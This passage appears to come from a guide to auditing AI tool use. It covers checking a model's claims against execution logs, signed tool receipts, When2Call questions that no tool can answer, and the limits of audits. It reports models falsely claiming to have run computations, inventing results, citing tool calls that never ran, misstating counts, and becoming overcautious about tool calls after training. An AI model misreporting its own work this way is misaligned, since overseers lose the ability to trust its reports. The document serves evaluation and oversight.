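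The test of irrelevant wording should include labels, tags and phrases that might have appeared near tool calls in training, since Yang and colleagues were able to create such associations on purpose. With 1,000 separate questions in each version and a call rate near 50%, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so a difference of two or three points is weak evidence that the model responds to the wording. Using the same questions in both versions usually reduces this error.

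### Checking claims against the log

These tests don't show whether the model describes its own work truthfully. To check that, the evaluator needs a log written by the software that runs the tools. Whenever the model claims to have computed something, run code or looked something up, the evaluator must find the executed call and output that match the claim. The table shows what the log might contain when a model writes that it ran a multiplication in Python.

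| Call in the log | Output in the log | Product in the answer | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 30,790,264 | False claim, right number |
| `4817 x 6392`, rejected before running | None | 30,780,264 | False claim, invented result |
| `4817 * 6329` | 30486793 | 30,486,793 | True claim, wrong input |
| `4817 * 6392` | 30790264 | 30,780,264 | True claim, miscopied result |
| `4817 * 6392` | 30790264 | 30,790,264 | Supported |

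An evaluator who checked only the final number would pass the first row. The log must also distinguish calls that the software rejected from calls that ran and failed, as the records in *Epistemic Guard* (2026) do. A rejected call usually indicates a problem with how the model writes requests, while a failure during the run may be the tool's fault. The evaluator has to search the whole log to establish that the model never used a tool, but can check a claim about one call's input against that call. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) builds both rules into its automatic checks.

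Gurram tested a checker of this kind on simulated tools. It verifies that the agent called the right tools, that they ran with the correct inputs, that any change to a calendar or an order took place, and that the values in the answer came from the right outputs. In 1,085 pairs of runs, Gurram replaced one input in the agent's first call with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester for London. The error rate measured by the checker rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. The rate measured by a panel of three AI judges, which saw a description of the task instead of the log, rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

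The checker needs a correct answer key. In 360 of 945 tasks, the expected calls stored with the test contradicted the question the agent had received, so Gurram had to derive new ones from the questions. A simpler monitor ignored what numbers meant and stopped any answer containing a number absent from every tool output. By a rough text-matching measure, only 24% of the 62 answers it stopped were wrong, which was lower than the overall error rate. It failed partly because it treated list numbering and parts of dates as results.

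An audit needs a log of what each call contained as well as a count of calls. When GPT-5.1 did sums in its browser, as described in the OpenAI passage that Jayjader quoted, a count would have recorded searches, but a log would have shown that the requests contained sums.

A log that the model can edit is poor evidence of which tools it called. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the software signs a receipt for every call, using a secret key that the model never receives. The system then compares the model's reply with the receipts. In a test with planted errors, it detected 94.2% of references to calls that had never run and 87.6% of misstated counts, such as five emails when the tool had found three. The planted references used call identifiers that didn't exist, which are easier to catch than a vague "I checked this". When an outside agent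 keeps its own log, the system repeats the calculation instead. This takes almost no time for a multiplication, but it confirms only the number and doesn't show that the agent ran anything.

A log also records what a tool reported, which may differ from what it did. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) examined 34 tools from four agent tests, all meant to change data, and found seven defects. One tool in a clinical test returned a success message for each attempted change to a patient's record, although the test's designers had built it never to change any record. For actions such as refunds, the evaluator therefore has to inspect the account as well as the log.

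### When no suitable tool exists

An audit should also include questions that none of the available tools can answer. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) provides 3,652 questions with four possible responses: answering directly, calling a tool, asking the user for missing information, and admitting that the available tools can't answer the question. In one example, the model can search student records but the user asks for grades. Every question requires outside information, so any direct answer counts as made up.

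In 258 of When2Call's questions, the model has no tools. Llama 3.1 8B preferred to call a nonexistent tool on 67% of these questions and Qwen2.5 72B on 23%. GPT-4o's rate was 26%, but OpenAI's models were tested on only 18 such questions. These models are now old. Tests in which the tools are unrelated to the question can miss unwarranted tool calls. The tool-calling model xLAM 7B scored 79.8% on a test of that kind but 42.7% on When2Call, where the tools look more relevant.

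A model can also become too cautious about calling tools. When Ross and colleagues added their examples to the supervised training of an eight-billion-parameter model, its accuracy rose from 49.1% to 68.2% on When2Call but fell from 62.2% to 57.5% on a separate test of ordinary tool calls. Training on pairs of better and worse responses instead gave 70.0% on When2Call and 62.5% on the other test. An audit that contained only questions without a suitable tool would not have revealed the drop in accuracy on ordinary tool calls after supervised training.

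When2Call can't show whether a model needs a calculator, because Ross and colleagues removed calculation questions. They explain that such questions involve a trade-off between accuracy and computing resources, so no single response is right for every user. An evaluator can add a calculation question, such as asking for 4,817 × 6,392 when the only available tool reports the weather. A direct answer is acceptable if the model says it worked out the product without a tool.

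### What the results don't cover

An audit describes how one model behaves with particular tools, questions and software. Good decisions about when to use a calculator are only weak evidence that the model will make good decisions about a paid search or a tool that issues refunds. A model can even overuse one tool and underuse another, as Qwen3-8B did with a calculator and a search tool, respectively.

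An audit also cannot rule out rare failures. In *Tool-Existence Hallucination Is Tier-Dependent*, Akash and Gupta found no calls to nonexistent tools among 2,599 calls by five versions of Anthropic's models. At 95% confidence, the rate is at most 0.115%, or up to 1,150 such calls in a million. This bound applies to the five versions together. If each made a fifth of the calls, the bound for any one of them is about 0.6%.

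Results for one model don't carry over to others in the same family. Akash and Gupta also tested six sizes of Qwen3. The rate was 0% for the smallest, rose to 1.87% at 14 billion parameters and returned to 0% at 32 billion. New versions can also introduce new faults, as GPT-5.1 did because of a training bug.

The evaluator therefore has to repeat the audit for each new version, starting with the no-tool runs. If the new model multiplies better than the old one, an evaluator who reuses the old labels will count its correct direct answers as missed calls. The evaluator can keep the same questions to make the versions comparable, but has to label them again from the new model's no-tool runs.
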